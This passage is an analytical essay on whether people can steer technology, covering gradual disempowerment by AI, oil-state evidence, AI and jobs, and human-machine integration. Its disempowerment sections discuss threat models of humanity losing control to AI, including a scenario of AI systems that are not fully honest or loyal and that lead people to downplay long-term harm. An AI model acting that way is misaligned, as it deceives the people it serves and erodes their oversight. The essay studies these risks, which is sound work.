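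A defender of the autonomous technology thesis can reply, as Vinge did, that governments compete too. If the taxed industry exports its goods, foreign firms that use the machine may take its customers. So a rule has to cover the important rivals, or the country has to be able to manage without the technology. A country can usually cope with more expensive electricity, but it may not survive a war against a better-armed neighbour. The argument from competition is therefore much stronger for weapons than for household goods.

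Some writers were optimistic about worldwide rules. In *Man Plus*, McHale (1972) agreed with Ellul that technology had so far evolved with little conscious control, but thought that global communications might make mankind "self-steering" for the first time. He pointed to the international bodies that run the postal system and allocate radio frequencies. But these are easy cases, because a broadcaster who uses someone else's frequency also spoils his own signal, whereas a fishing fleet that breaks an agreement earns an extra 2 million.

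Donges and colleagues answer Haff with the idea of "macro-agency", the capacity of collective bodies such as states to govern and transform large technological systems. It arises from individuals acting through networks and is not a separate will. It is limited because these bodies are bound by their own rules and past decisions. For example, a rapid switch to renewable energy is difficult because owners of fossil fuel plants want to recover their investments and much of society wants to keep using the plants.

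Donges and colleagues see "at best mixed evidence" that technology develops independently of human intentions. One of their arguments is that if Haff were right, efforts to reach the United Nations' sustainable development goals would be futile. This is a reason to hope Haff is wrong, but it is not evidence against his view.

They also mention evidence on the other side. World3, the computer model behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, simulates population, capital, farming, resources and pollution without any planner who makes decisions. They say it has matched events since the early 1970s remarkably well, which suggests that four decades of policy changed the global totals rather little. This gives Haff some support, but the model could also have matched events if people were able to change course and didn't.

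A better argument is that people can react to theories about themselves. Donges and colleagues cite research showing that economic theories sometimes change behaviour enough to become true or false. The autonomous technology thesis could work the same way. If a government believes nobody can steer technology, it has no reason to try, and its failure to act then seems to confirm the belief.

### Nuclear power in Germany

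These accounts put human agency, feedback and steering in different places.

| Account | Who or what acts | Main feedback | Who could steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler | People who buy and improve machines | Useful machines lead people to make more | Nobody, unless people destroy all machines |
| Ellul | Technique as a whole | Techniques cause problems that call for more techniques | Large numbers of people who assert their freedom |
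| Mumford | The megamachine | Automation removes people who could resist it | People who disobey and cut the system back |
| Winner | People who adapt without asking questions | Goals shift to suit the available means | Citizens who examine the alternatives |
| Haff | The technosphere | People maintain the system that supports them | No single person |
| Land | Capital and technology together | Commerce and industry drive each other | Nobody, though institutions can brake |
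| Pinch and Bijker | Groups with different needs | Users' reactions change the design | Groups with a voice in the design |
| Hughes | System builders, within growing constraints | Investment and skills create interests in growth | Many people early on, fewer later |
| Donges and colleagues | Individuals and collective bodies | Society and technology shape each other | States and other collective bodies |

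Germany's decision to give up nuclear power, an example from Donges and colleagues' paper, shows how these accounts differ in practice. In 1975 protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in the south-west, and it was never built. In 2000 the government and the power companies agreed to phase out nuclear power. A later government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, but reversed that decision after the Fukushima disaster in Japan in March 2011 and closed eight of the seventeen reactors. The last three closed in April 2023.

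The competitive argument could explain why a country stops building reactors, since new ones are very expensive. It is less able to explain why Germany closed working reactors. Their owners had already paid for construction, and a working reactor is fairly cheap to run. If the more efficient technique always wins, Germany should have kept them until repairs became too expensive.

Ellul could answer that Germany only replaced one technique with others, such as wind turbines and gas plants, and still depends on electricity. Haff could say much the same about the technosphere. But both could have said this even if the reactors had stayed open, so the case doesn't test their broader claims. On Land's account, a country that slows technological development should fall behind. German industry has suffered from high energy prices, but the loss of cheap Russian gas in 2022 makes it hard to tell how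 much the closures contributed.

The social shaping approach implies that results will differ where different groups prevail. France used much the same kind of reactor and still gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power. This is good evidence that countries need not all follow the same path, although the approach explains such differences afterwards better than it predicts them.

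Hughes's account fits the timing best. Protesters stopped the reactor at Wyhl before there was much investment to protect, while closing the working reactors took 23 years, several governments and a disaster abroad. Hughes thought a catastrophe could help break a system's momentum.

Donges and colleagues were right that a state could abandon a major technology and that fossil fuels would be harder to give up. German law allows coal-fired power until 2038, and critics of the nuclear exit argue that the country should have closed its coal plants before its low-carbon nuclear ones. The nuclear decision also applied only to Germany, and German voters have no say in China's continued construction of reactors.

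## How people could lose influence as machines replace them

German governments listened to opponents of nuclear power partly because they needed votes. Even without elections, they would still have needed people to pay taxes, do the country's work and staff its police. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this second kind of need protects people more than they realise, and that AI could slowly remove it.

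### The argument in six steps

Kulveit and colleagues start by claiming that economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want. These systems often fail, and nothing guarantees that they will keep serving people.

The second step is that people influence these systems in two ways. Explicit influence is what people do to steer a system deliberately, such as voting or choosing what to buy. Implicit influence comes from being needed, because a system that runs on human labour and thought has to keep people alive and fairly willing to cooperate. A café serves coffee that people like because its customers have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. In the United States, pay for labour has been around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70% of GDP.

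Even a dictator has a reason to build schools if he wants a productive economy and a motivated army. His soldiers and police can also refuse to obey him. In Leipzig in October 1989, about 70,000 people marched against the East German government, and the security forces let them pass. Cultures depend on people too. Beliefs and customs could spread only through people, so a creed that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them.

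Third, AI weakens this dependence. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people at nearly all mental work. Competition pushes firms to switch to AI, and so do payroll taxes and minimum wages, which employers owe for people but not for software. Firms that expect to automate a job also stop training people to do it, which makes automation even more attractive.

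Fourth, economies and states already reward some activities that harm people, and AI may be more effective at them. A company that earns money by keeping people on their phones could use AI to find out what keeps each of them awake.

In the fifth step, losses of influence in one system spread to the others. Tobacco companies used their money for decades to influence laws and public attitudes. Firms that profit from replacing workers could do the same, and the resulting laws would bring them more profit and influence.

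At the end of the process, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss, in which people may be richer than today but direct a shrinking share of the economy, from an absolute loss, in which people can't afford land, energy or food because AI systems outcompete people for them. They think the loss could be permanent and might lead to human extinction. This last step is the least certain, because it requires machines to replace people almost completely in all three systems.

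History doesn't fit the second step neatly. Slave plantations depended completely on enslaved people, who had very little influence over them, so being needed is not enough to give people influence. It isn't always necessary either. Few employers need pensioners' work, but democracies spend heavily on pensioners, partly because they vote. However, pensioners have allies among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and a whole population without work would not.

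### A state that stops living on wages

Suppose a state collects 80 billion a year in taxes on wages and 20 billion in taxes on company profits. If a tenth of its workers stop work for a year, it loses 8 billion, or 8% of its revenue, even before counting lost taxes on profits. Now suppose machines take over most of the work, and the state's revenue doubles, with 10 billion coming from wages and 190 billion from automated firms. If a tenth of the remaining workers stop work for a year, the state loses only 1 billion, or 0.5% of its revenue.

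| What citizens can do | What makes it effective | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | Officials who accept the result | Legally the same |
| Sue the government | Courts that people can understand and afford | Legally the same |
| Boycott a company | Money to spend | Works if they have an income other than wages |
| Strike | Employers who need workers | Much weaker |
| Refuse to pay tax | A state that needs their money | Much weaker |
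| Refuse orders as soldiers, police or clerks | A state that needs people to carry them out | The same until machines do these jobs |

A strike shows that the two kinds of influence overlap. Workers strike deliberately, but the strike works only if their employer needs them.

Citizens in this example keep their formal rights, but the government would lose much less by taking them away. It still depends on people to enforce its decisions, unless it also automates its police and army. Kulveit and colleagues think AI surveillance could also let the government stop protests before they grow.

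Some of the lost influence goes to the owners of the automated firms. If five firms pay equal shares of the 190 billion, each provides 19% of the state's revenue, so one firm's threat to move abroad would worry the government more than a large strike would.

*Position* (2026) argues that states should tax AI use before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. But the tax would make states more dependent on AI for revenue, and that dependence is what causes them to lose the incentive. Acting early helps only if citizens use the influence they still have to secure rights as well as money.

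### The comparison with oil states

A "rentier state" lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its people's work. Kulveit and colleagues cite these states as an existing example of their argument. If the argument is right, oil should make a government less democratic than it would otherwise be. Many studies have found this pattern, which political scientists call the resource curse.

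Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that oil-rich countries may differ from others in ways those studies had not measured. They collected data going back to 1800 and checked whether each of 53 resource-reliant countries became less democratic as its resource income rose. They found this in 8 countries, the opposite in 19, and no clear pattern in the other 26. They concluded there was no resource curse.

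Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data. They pointed out that a country with oil can become more democratic and still be less democratic than it would have been without oil, so researchers have to compare it with countries that have none. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil income moved to democracy at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without it did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries with more than $500 of oil income per person as producers, the difference was fivefold.

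Their explanation fits the argument about implicit influence well. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Governments then took over the industry, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Oil therefore seems to have protected dictators only once the money went to them, although Andersen and Ross say they can't prove this was the cause. Lall (2016) used statistical estimates to fill gaps in the data behind several influential studies and also found a curse only since the nationalisations.

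The size of the effect is less clear. Andersen and Ross estimate that when a country's oil income rises by $2,618 per person, its score on a 100-point scale of democracy falls over five years by one point if they assume the curse began in 1980, and by 4.7 points if they assume 1984. Even among oil producers since 1984, oil explains only about 3% of the variation in these scores. Andersen and Ross consider these figures too low, because their model combines dictatorships with democracies, and other research finds that oil has no average effect on democracies.

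In *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, Masi and Ricciuti compared each of 12 countries that had an oil shock with a weighted mix of countries that had looked similar beforehand but had no shock. In most cases oil made the country less democratic in the long run, but it did not harm countries that were already highly democratic. This exception matters because some of the countries leading in AI are democracies. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined the results of earlier studies and found that oil was associated with less democracy overall, though the association varied with a country's region and institutions.

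There is therefore fairly good evidence that a government with its own income can resist demands for democracy, but much less evidence that an established democracy will decay if it gains such an income. Norway was a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one.

The comparison could also understate the danger. Most Norwegians still work and pay tax, and every oil state still needs people as soldiers, police and officials. AI might give a government money, as oil does, and also replace the people who carry out its orders.

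### How far replacement has gone

The best-known evidence that AI is replacing workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), in which the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied American payroll records. Since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Employment of older workers in the same jobs had held steady or grown. An August 2026 update by the same economists puts employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers, but reports no widespread displacement.

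AI may be only part of the explanation. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The economists adjusted for shocks that affect a whole firm, but a firm in trouble may cut its junior programmers first.

Other studies found little or no effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. They found no significant effect of AI chatbots on pay or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than about 1%. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale reported that the mix of American occupations had changed only slightly faster since the release of ChatGPT than it did in the early years of the internet.

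These results are compatible, because firms can hire fewer beginners without dismissing anyone, and young people in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce. The Danish surveys also ended in 2024, before AI agents could do much work on their own.

There is less evidence about how many decisions people have delegated. Anthropic's figure for the share of its research that Claude leads covers only one company, which also sells the technology. In September 2025 Edi Rama, the prime minister of Albania, appointed an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement and said it would decide who won government contracts. The presidential decree made Rama responsible for Diella. A person therefore kept legal authority, but it is unclear how closely anyone examines Diella's choices.

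None of this evidence measures political influence. If a 23-year-old can't find a job as a programmer, the government still needs her vote and her parents' taxes. People could also lose influence without losing their jobs, if their work became little more than approving a machine's decisions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. A direct test would check whether governments respond less to citizens as wages provide less of their revenue, but nobody can run that test yet because AI has not reduced any country's wage income enough.

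### Whether owners and voters would keep control

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* includes an objection to the idea that better decision-makers take over. People already own software that is far better than they are at many tasks, and they don't generally lose power to it, even when it makes many decisions for them. For example, a navigation program finds a better route than its owner would, but the owner still chooses the destination. This is more reassuring about a program with one job whose result the owner can check than about an AI system that runs a whole company and reports on its own performance.

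*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes on the paper, offers a more detailed reply. If people stop earning wages, that income goes to the owners of capital, who are people as long as AI systems can't own property. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition from cheap copies might push those wages down to the cost of running the machines, and governments could tax the rest. The owners of capital would also decide what to buy, so they would still influence which products and ideas succeeded.

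On this view, the more likely danger is that a few people end up with almost all the power. According to the notes, it is hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and a handful of AI companies could all lose control if they had honest AI advisers to warn them, since so few people should be able to reach an agreement. The notes include a guess, with no calculation behind it, that everyone losing power despite well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

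This is a good reply to the claim that all of humanity would lose influence, but it offers little comfort to people who don't own much. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales makes a related distinction between a cruel dictator losing control of a society and a democratic public losing it.

Owners may also lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that the English landed aristocracy held a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example shows that owners can lose relative influence when the fast-growing parts of an economy belong to others. But the aristocracy lost its power to other people, so the example doesn't show that machines could take power from everyone.

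The notes also describe how everyone might lose out. In this scenario, about 20 AI companies compete across several rival countries, and their systems don't seek power but aren't fully honest or loyal. People who hand over more decisions get ahead of their neighbours and adopt beliefs that justify it. They come to prefer AI that plays down the long-term harm, and the people who still want the truth become a shrinking minority. The scenario is coherent, but it depends on AI staying slightly untrustworthy for years while people have strong reasons to improve it.

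The usual answer for people without capital is redistribution. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a form of corporation for AI agents, argues that governments can direct some of the gains from automation to people who lose their jobs, and that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. A column in Arab News points out that technology leaders such as Sam Altman of OpenAI want to share the returns from AI but not ownership or control of it.

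Kulveit and colleagues reply that redistribution shifts the burden from the economy to the state. A worker who loses a salary of 40,000 and receives the same amount from the state can buy the same things as before. But the state, unlike the employer, gets no work in return, so it can reduce the payment without losing anything except perhaps votes.

Alaska shows how this can work out in a democracy. Since 1982 it has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend to $1,022 by vetoing about half of its funding, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising full dividends, but in most years since, the legislature has paid less than the old formula required. Voters had enough influence to keep the dividend but not to restore it fully. Most of them also had jobs, so they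 depended on it less than people without wages would.

### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat people as onlookers and include feedback that makes the problem worse but not the negative feedback that would slow it. People have often organised against technologies they felt threatened them, as the Luddites did when they broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812. Jedlička expects AI to provoke stronger opposition, because many of the threatened workers are highly skilled and may be better able to organise. He also imagines an opposing group of "AI-loyalists", whose income would depend on the technology.

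He thinks the conflict could start before machines are good enough to replace most people. He uses "social singularity" to mean a break in the life of a society that is caused by expecting advanced AI and is strong enough to change how AI develops. If many people believe a prediction of disempowerment, their reaction could therefore keep it from coming true.

Jedlička also doubts that the loss would be worldwide, because institutions differ. The European Union's protections for workers may soften the effects of job losses, and China's Communist Party can control how quickly companies introduce AI. But the Chinese example suggests only that some people could keep power, not that ordinary citizens would.

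The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues discuss ways to push back, including taxes on AI and laws that require human oversight, but they expect competition to weaken these measures and say little about who would fight for them. But Jedlička doesn't specify when resistance would succeed. He presents his paper as a way to widen the range of scenarios, not as a forecast, and accepts that events could follow the gradual account for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

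His historical examples are better evidence that people resist than that they win. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and factories kept installing the machines. Hollywood's screenwriters did better in 2023, when the studios agreed after a 148-day strike not to require writers to use AI. But the studios needed the writers, and the strike would have had much less effect if AI could already write equally popular scripts.

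*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a slow loss of influence gives people time to understand it and respond, perhaps with help from AI. This is an advantage over a sudden takeover. But if people's bargaining power depends on being needed, it shrinks while they wait. If it falls by 10% a year, about half is left after seven years. A growing economy could also hide the loss, because people may not object to losing influence while they are getting richer.

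### What each side needs to be true

The strong version of gradual disempowerment requires machines to replace people in nearly all important work, including the work of soldiers, police and officials. Rivalry between firms and states must also be strong enough to prevent agreements that would benefit all of them, and votes and property must stop giving people influence once those people are no longer needed. The oil studies support a weaker form of this last condition for dictatorships, but not for established democracies.

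The owners' reply holds only if AI systems serve their owners faithfully, even when the owners can't follow the details. Courts and police, whether human or automated, must also keep enforcing property rights. If both conditions are met, some people will stay in control, but perhaps very few.

Ordinary citizens also need their governments to be able to tax AI companies that threaten to move abroad, and to keep obeying election results even when they could safely ignore them. The best evidence that citizens can keep their influence would be a country where automated firms paid most of the taxes and an unpopular government still lost an election and left office.

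## How joining people and machines is supposed to keep people in control

If people lose influence because machines can replace them, one response is to build systems that can't work without people. *GPT is all you need* proposes a "Hybrid AGI", an artificial general intelligence made up of people and AI systems, with human minds as "irreplaceable components". Being needed would give people bargaining power, which would preserve their influence. But people are irreplaceable only if they contribute something that machines don't, and keep contributing it as the machines improve.

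Advocates of integration have proposed four ways to connect people with machines. A person can work with a computer as a partner, rely on it as an extension of her own mind, join a worldwide network that solves problems collectively, or connect her brain to a computer through an implant. Human goals enter these systems at different points and can be lost for different reasons.

### Working as partners

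The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wanted people and computers to depend on each other, like a fig tree that needs an insect to reproduce and the insect that needs the tree for food. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he contrasted this with systems that engineers had tried and failed to automate completely, where the remaining people mostly did the jobs that machines couldn't yet do.

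In 1957 J.C.R. Licklider kept a record of his working hours. About 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. Once he spent several hours converting the results of six experiments into a comparable form, and then needed only a few seconds to see what they showed. If a computer had done all the preparation instantly, he would have finished nearly seven times as fast. He knew that one man's record was a poor sample, but it explains the division of labour he proposed, in which people would set the goals, suggest hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between.

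Rapid feedback would keep the computer's work tied to those goals. Licklider imagined a commander who formulates a problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and next week, after the battle is over, gets a long sheet of numbers from a calculation that took 47 seconds. In a partnership, the commander would see each result at once and could change his question. Licklider also wanted people to deal with very unlikely events, because together they are often too common to ignore. If a system can fail in 1,000 rare ways, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of happening on a given day, something will go wrong on nearly one day in ten.

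Licklider did not expect the partnership to last for ever. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he accepted that machines might eventually dominate thinking. A group studying the Air Force's needs had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he said the fifteen might be ten or 500. The partnership has lasted much longer than fifteen years, but he gave no reason why it should continue once people are no longer better than machines at judging results.

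The engineer Douglas Engelbart, who later invented the computer mouse, thought of a trained person and her language, tools and methods as a single system. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), he describes tying a pencil to a brick to show how much tools matter. Writing with it was slow, tiring and imprecise, and anyone in a hurry had to write larger. If people had never had a better pencil, he argued, they would have kept fewer records and written fewer long arguments, and commerce and government would have developed differently. A new tool can therefore change what people think about as well as how quickly they work.

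Engelbart thought a person's control depended on her understanding. He wrote that when she makes the decision that solves a complex problem, it comes from the state of her mind at that moment, and everything the system did beforehand served to bring her mind to that state. By this standard, someone who approves a plan she doesn't understand would not be in control, even if she had a veto. Engelbart also recognised that somebody has to plan, select and supervise all the smaller steps. He called this the "executive capability" and thought it came from a person's habits, learned methods and intuition. An AI agent that plans its own steps takes over part of this job, so the work can continue without the person understanding it any better.

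### Thinking with a notebook or a chatbot

Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The extended mind* that part of a person's thinking can take place outside her head. They draw on cases like the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while imagining the same turn takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, so they use it to think as well as to act.

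Clark and Chalmers extend the argument to beliefs with an imaginary man named Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, on 53rd Street, and goes there. Another visitor, Inga, remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto, like Inga, believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up.

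Four features make the notebook much like a memory. Otto consults it when it is relevant, he can easily get at its contents, he automatically accepts what he reads, and he wrote each entry because he had consciously accepted it. His goals are his own, and the last feature ties the notebook's contents to his past judgement. Otto would walk to the wrong place if he had written down 51st Street by mistake or if a stranger had changed the entry. Clark and Chalmers leave open whether, in the second case, he would believe the new address.

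Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind partly because he trusts its contents automatically, but that trust also stops him from noticing the stranger's change. A person supervising a machine has to doubt it from time to time, and the more she doubts it, the less it resembles a part of her own mind. A closer connection can therefore weaken her control.

Unlike the notebook, generative AI produces text that its user has never seen or accepted. Clark and Chalmers weren't sure that earlier acceptance was necessary for belief, so an AI system might still count as part of someone's mind. But without that acceptance, nothing ties the text to what the person previously thought. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* describes a student who sets a goal, writes a prompt, and then reframes the problem because of the reply. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended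 cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, call such mixed processes "midtended" because they lie between creation that a person directs from within and thinking that extends into outside objects. For example, a tenant who asks an AI system to improve a letter to her landlord may accept a sentence threatening to sue. She hadn't planned to sue, but she may come to regard the plan as her own.

In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), the philosopher Andy Clark, who co-wrote the paper about Otto, argues that people have always used tools as part of their thinking and now need to get better at knowing when to trust the new ones. He cites a study which found that professional Go players made more original moves after a computer program beat the best of them. This is encouraging evidence that people can learn from a machine without just copying it. But Go players soon find out whether an unusual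 move wins games, while a voter who gets an opinion about pensions from a chatbot may not learn for thirty years whether it was a good one.

Clark and Chalmers asked where a mind ends, and answering that doesn't settle who is in control. A smoker's craving is part of his mind, but it may still make him smoke after he has decided to stop. An AI system could likewise become part of someone's mind and still lead her away from what she wanted.

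### The global brain

In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, Heylighen argues that the web can learn from its users much as ants find short routes to food without a leader. Each ant that finds food leaves a scent trail, other ants follow the stronger trails, and the scent on good routes grows stronger. Similarly, when people link to a useful page, Google ranks it higher, so more people find it. Heylighen expects such mechanisms to turn the web into a "global brain", an intelligent network of people and computers, and his extrapolation of past growth points to a date around 2040.

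People's goals enter this network through the traces they leave, such as links, visits and edits. On Wikipedia, feedback can keep the result close to what people want. Most contributors never meet, but each can correct what the others wrote. The site also stores every earlier version, so anyone can undo a bad change.

Traces are a less reliable guide to people's preferences when the network influences them. Suppose two equally good pages have had 60 and 40 visits, and a ranking program sends 80% of the next 1,000 visitors to the first page and the rest to the second. The totals become 860 and 240, which looks like a strong preference for the first page, although the ranking caused almost all of the difference. Heylighen also expects swarms of software agents to travel the same routes on their users' behalf. If agents made nine out of ten visits and their traces counted the same as people's,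 people's own choices would have a tenth of the weight.

Heylighen predicts that the medium through which people interact will come to "direct, and eventually control" their interactions to get the most benefit from cooperation. He describes the result as a metasystem transition, the cybernetician Valentin Turchin's term for separate systems combining into a larger one with a new level of control. Single cells combined into animals this way. The comparison is worrying for anyone who hopes to stay in charge, because an animal's body keeps its cells alive only as long as they are useful to it.

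Heylighen (2007) answers in a companion paper, *The Global Superorganism*, that tighter integration should bring people more freedom and diversity, because hierarchies decline as networks grow. He compares society to a colonial organism such as a sponge, whose cells can survive on their own as well as together. The freedom to leave would give people some influence over the network. However, most city dwellers could not feed themselves for long without the systems that supply them, and the specialisation Heylighen describes makes leaving harder.

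The future network that Veitas and Weinbaum describe includes people, machines and mixtures of the two. They argue that the interactions among these agents shape society much more than the agents' individual characteristics do. If so, a network could keep working well while machines gradually replaced its human members, and a global brain might be intelligent and stable without serving people's goals.

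### Lee on coevolution

In *Are We Losing Control?*, the computer scientist Edward Lee argues that people and technology are already joined. He used to regard the software he wrote as his own creation, but after forty years as an engineer he concluded that existing programs, languages and tools had shaped it more than his decisions had. He compares engineers to sources of mutation, because they produce variations and the surrounding culture determines which ones spread. He quotes a French philosopher's remark that the sea itself fashions the fishing boats of Brittany, because nobody copies a boat that has sunk.

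Users and technology also change each other, as Facebook and its users have done. Lee suggests that if people had been happy to pay for social networking, companies might have designed it quite differently. He therefore recommends educating users as well as regulating producers.

Lee argues that people aren't losing control because they never had it. He thinks they can only "nudge" the process, though he adds that gentle nudging can redirect even a supertanker. But a captain who reliably reaches port by gentle nudging controls the ship, at least under Chin and colleagues' definition. Lee has good evidence that no designer determines the whole result, but his standard for control is so high that almost nobody could meet it.

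The boat example also shows that integration can work for or against people, depending on what selection favours. The sea eliminates boats that drown sailors, so selection there happens to favour what sailors want. If an app spreads because it keeps people awake at night, selection works against them, even if they and the app have adapted closely to each other.

### The speed objection

Suppose a task takes a person 100 hours, including five hours of judgement, such as choosing between designs or deciding whether a result is good enough. Machines then learn to do the other 95 hours of work 100 times faster, in 57 minutes. The whole task now takes about six hours, five of them spent on the person's judgement. If a machine also makes the judgements 100 times faster, the task takes one hour.

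Skipping the person's judgement would have saved only 5% of the time before the machines arrived, but now it saves 83%. She is no slower than before, but the rest of the work takes so little time that she causes most of the delay, and her share of it grows as the machines get faster.

| Speed of the machines | With five hours of human judgement | Machines alone | How many times longer with the person |
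|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times a person's | 14.5 hours | 10 hours | 1.45 |
| 100 times | 5.95 hours | 1 hour | 5.95 |
| 1,000 times | 5.1 hours | 6 minutes | 51 |

A firm that keeps a person involved may lose customers to a firm that finishes sooner without them. This same argument from competition threatens partnership most, because Licklider's human partner takes part throughout the work. The argument assumes that the machine's judgement is good enough for customers to accept, since otherwise finishing sooner is no advantage.

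A delay also reduces output less when there are many separate tasks. Suppose a machine working alone can complete 40 tasks in a 40-hour week. If each task also needs five hours of human judgement, the firm needs 200 hours of human work, or five full-time employees. While one employee considers a design, the machine can work on another's. The firm has to pay five salaries, but it still completes 40 tasks a week. Licklider proposed a similar solution in 1960. Computers were then too fast and expensive to wait for one user, so he wanted many users to share them. But each of the firm's tasks still takes about six hours, which is too slow for a stock trader or an air defence crew who need an answer in seconds.

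People can also set goals without taking part in every step. If a person spends one hour on instructions and a final check, and machines do the remaining 99 hours of work in 59 minutes, the task takes about two hours instead of six. One set of instructions may cover hundreds of similar tasks, so the delay that the person adds to each could almost disappear. This works well for problems that people can state in advance. Licklider wanted partnership partly because people can't do that for many problems, and he quoted the mathematician Henri Poincaré's remark that the real difficulty is to know what the question is. For example, an architect's client may discover what she wants only after seeing three designs she dislikes.

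A person's judgement is sometimes worth the delay. Suppose waiting five hours for it costs a firm $10,000, and a serious mistake would cost the firm $1 million. If the person lowers the chance of a serious mistake by two percentage points, she saves an average of $20,000 and the firm should keep her. If she lowers it by only half a point, she saves $5,000 and the firm has a financial reason to remove her. It may remove her even in the first case if most of the damage would fall on other people.

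A rule that applies to every competitor can change this calculation by requiring human judgement. In November 2024, for example, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Lee doubts that keeping a person in the process necessarily helps, since AI systems are already very effective at influencing human decisions. If a machine selects all the information an officer sees and recommends an attack, she may approve it with little judgement of her own. A rule would have to require her approval and also give her time and independent information.

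### Implants as a way to keep up

Some advocates of integration would rather speed people up. Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, argues that phones and computers have already made people cyborgs, but that the connection is very slow because people have to type with their thumbs. In 2019 he said that a fast link between brain and computer would let people "go along for the ride" with AI, though the phrase suggests they would be passengers without control over it.

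Ray Kurzweil's plan is more ambitious. He expects microscopic robots in the brain's blood vessels to connect its outer layer, the neocortex, to computers in the 2030s, so that people could think with much more than their own neurons. In both plans, the machine would get its goals directly from a person's brain, and the person would immediately notice what it did with them. How well this works depends on how much information can pass between the brain and the machine and how quickly the person can use it.

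In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge guessed that a brain-computer link of 100 bits per second would greatly help people paralysed by strokes, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second. He warned that the optic nerve connection would require an enormous number of precisely placed electrodes, and that adding it to the brain's existing pathways would be much harder.

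People deliberately communicate far more slowly than that. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Neuron, 2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits per second, in activities from typing to solving a Rubik's cube, while the senses take in around a billion bits per second. A good typist produces 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second, and each character carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. A 2019 comparison of 17 languages by Christophe Coupé and colleagues put speech at about 39 bits per second, but their method took less account of how predictable words are in context.

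Implants have made impressive progress towards these rates:

| Result | Who used the implant | Speed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willett and colleagues, 2023 | A woman with ALS, a disease that causes paralysis | 62 words a minute | About three words in four correct |
| Card and colleagues, 2024 | A man with ALS | About 32 words a minute | 97.5% of words correct |
| Neuralink, 2024 | A man with a spinal injury | 8 bits per second, moving a cursor | The rate already allows for errors |

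The first two systems turned attempted speech into text. For someone who can barely speak, 32 reliable words a minute is a large improvement. But by the method Zheng and Meister use for typing, that is less than 3 bits per second, and 62 words a minute is about 5 before allowing for errors. Ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute. Neuralink's figure comes from the company, which reported that its engineers scored about 10 bits per second on the same test with a mouse. These implants restored some of the abilities their users had lost to illness or injury, but they didn't let anyone communicate faster than a healthy person with ordinary equipment.

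In 2025 another company, Paradromics, reported more than 200 bits per second in sheep. Its device recorded from the part of the brain that processes sound while researchers played sounds to the animals. The experiment shows that electrodes can pick up much more information than the human trials have used, but not that a person could choose what to say at 200 bits per second.

Zheng and Meister think a faster connection wouldn't help Musk much, because the limit is in the brain, and they suggest he might as well use a telephone. This seems right for decisions that someone can state in a few words, but it may be too pessimistic about other kinds of thought. An engineer who can picture a new valve in a second may need ten minutes to draw it, and an implant that transmitted the picture would save her nearly all of that time.

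A faster link would also need some way to distinguish what a person intends to communicate from what she only thinks. Typing already does this, because people seldom type a sentence by accident. In a 2025 study in the journal Cell, Erin Kunz and colleagues found that implants could partly decode words that people with paralysis only imagined saying, including some they hadn't been asked to produce. As a safeguard, the researchers tested a system that started decoding only after the user imagined a password, which it recognised more than 98% of the time.

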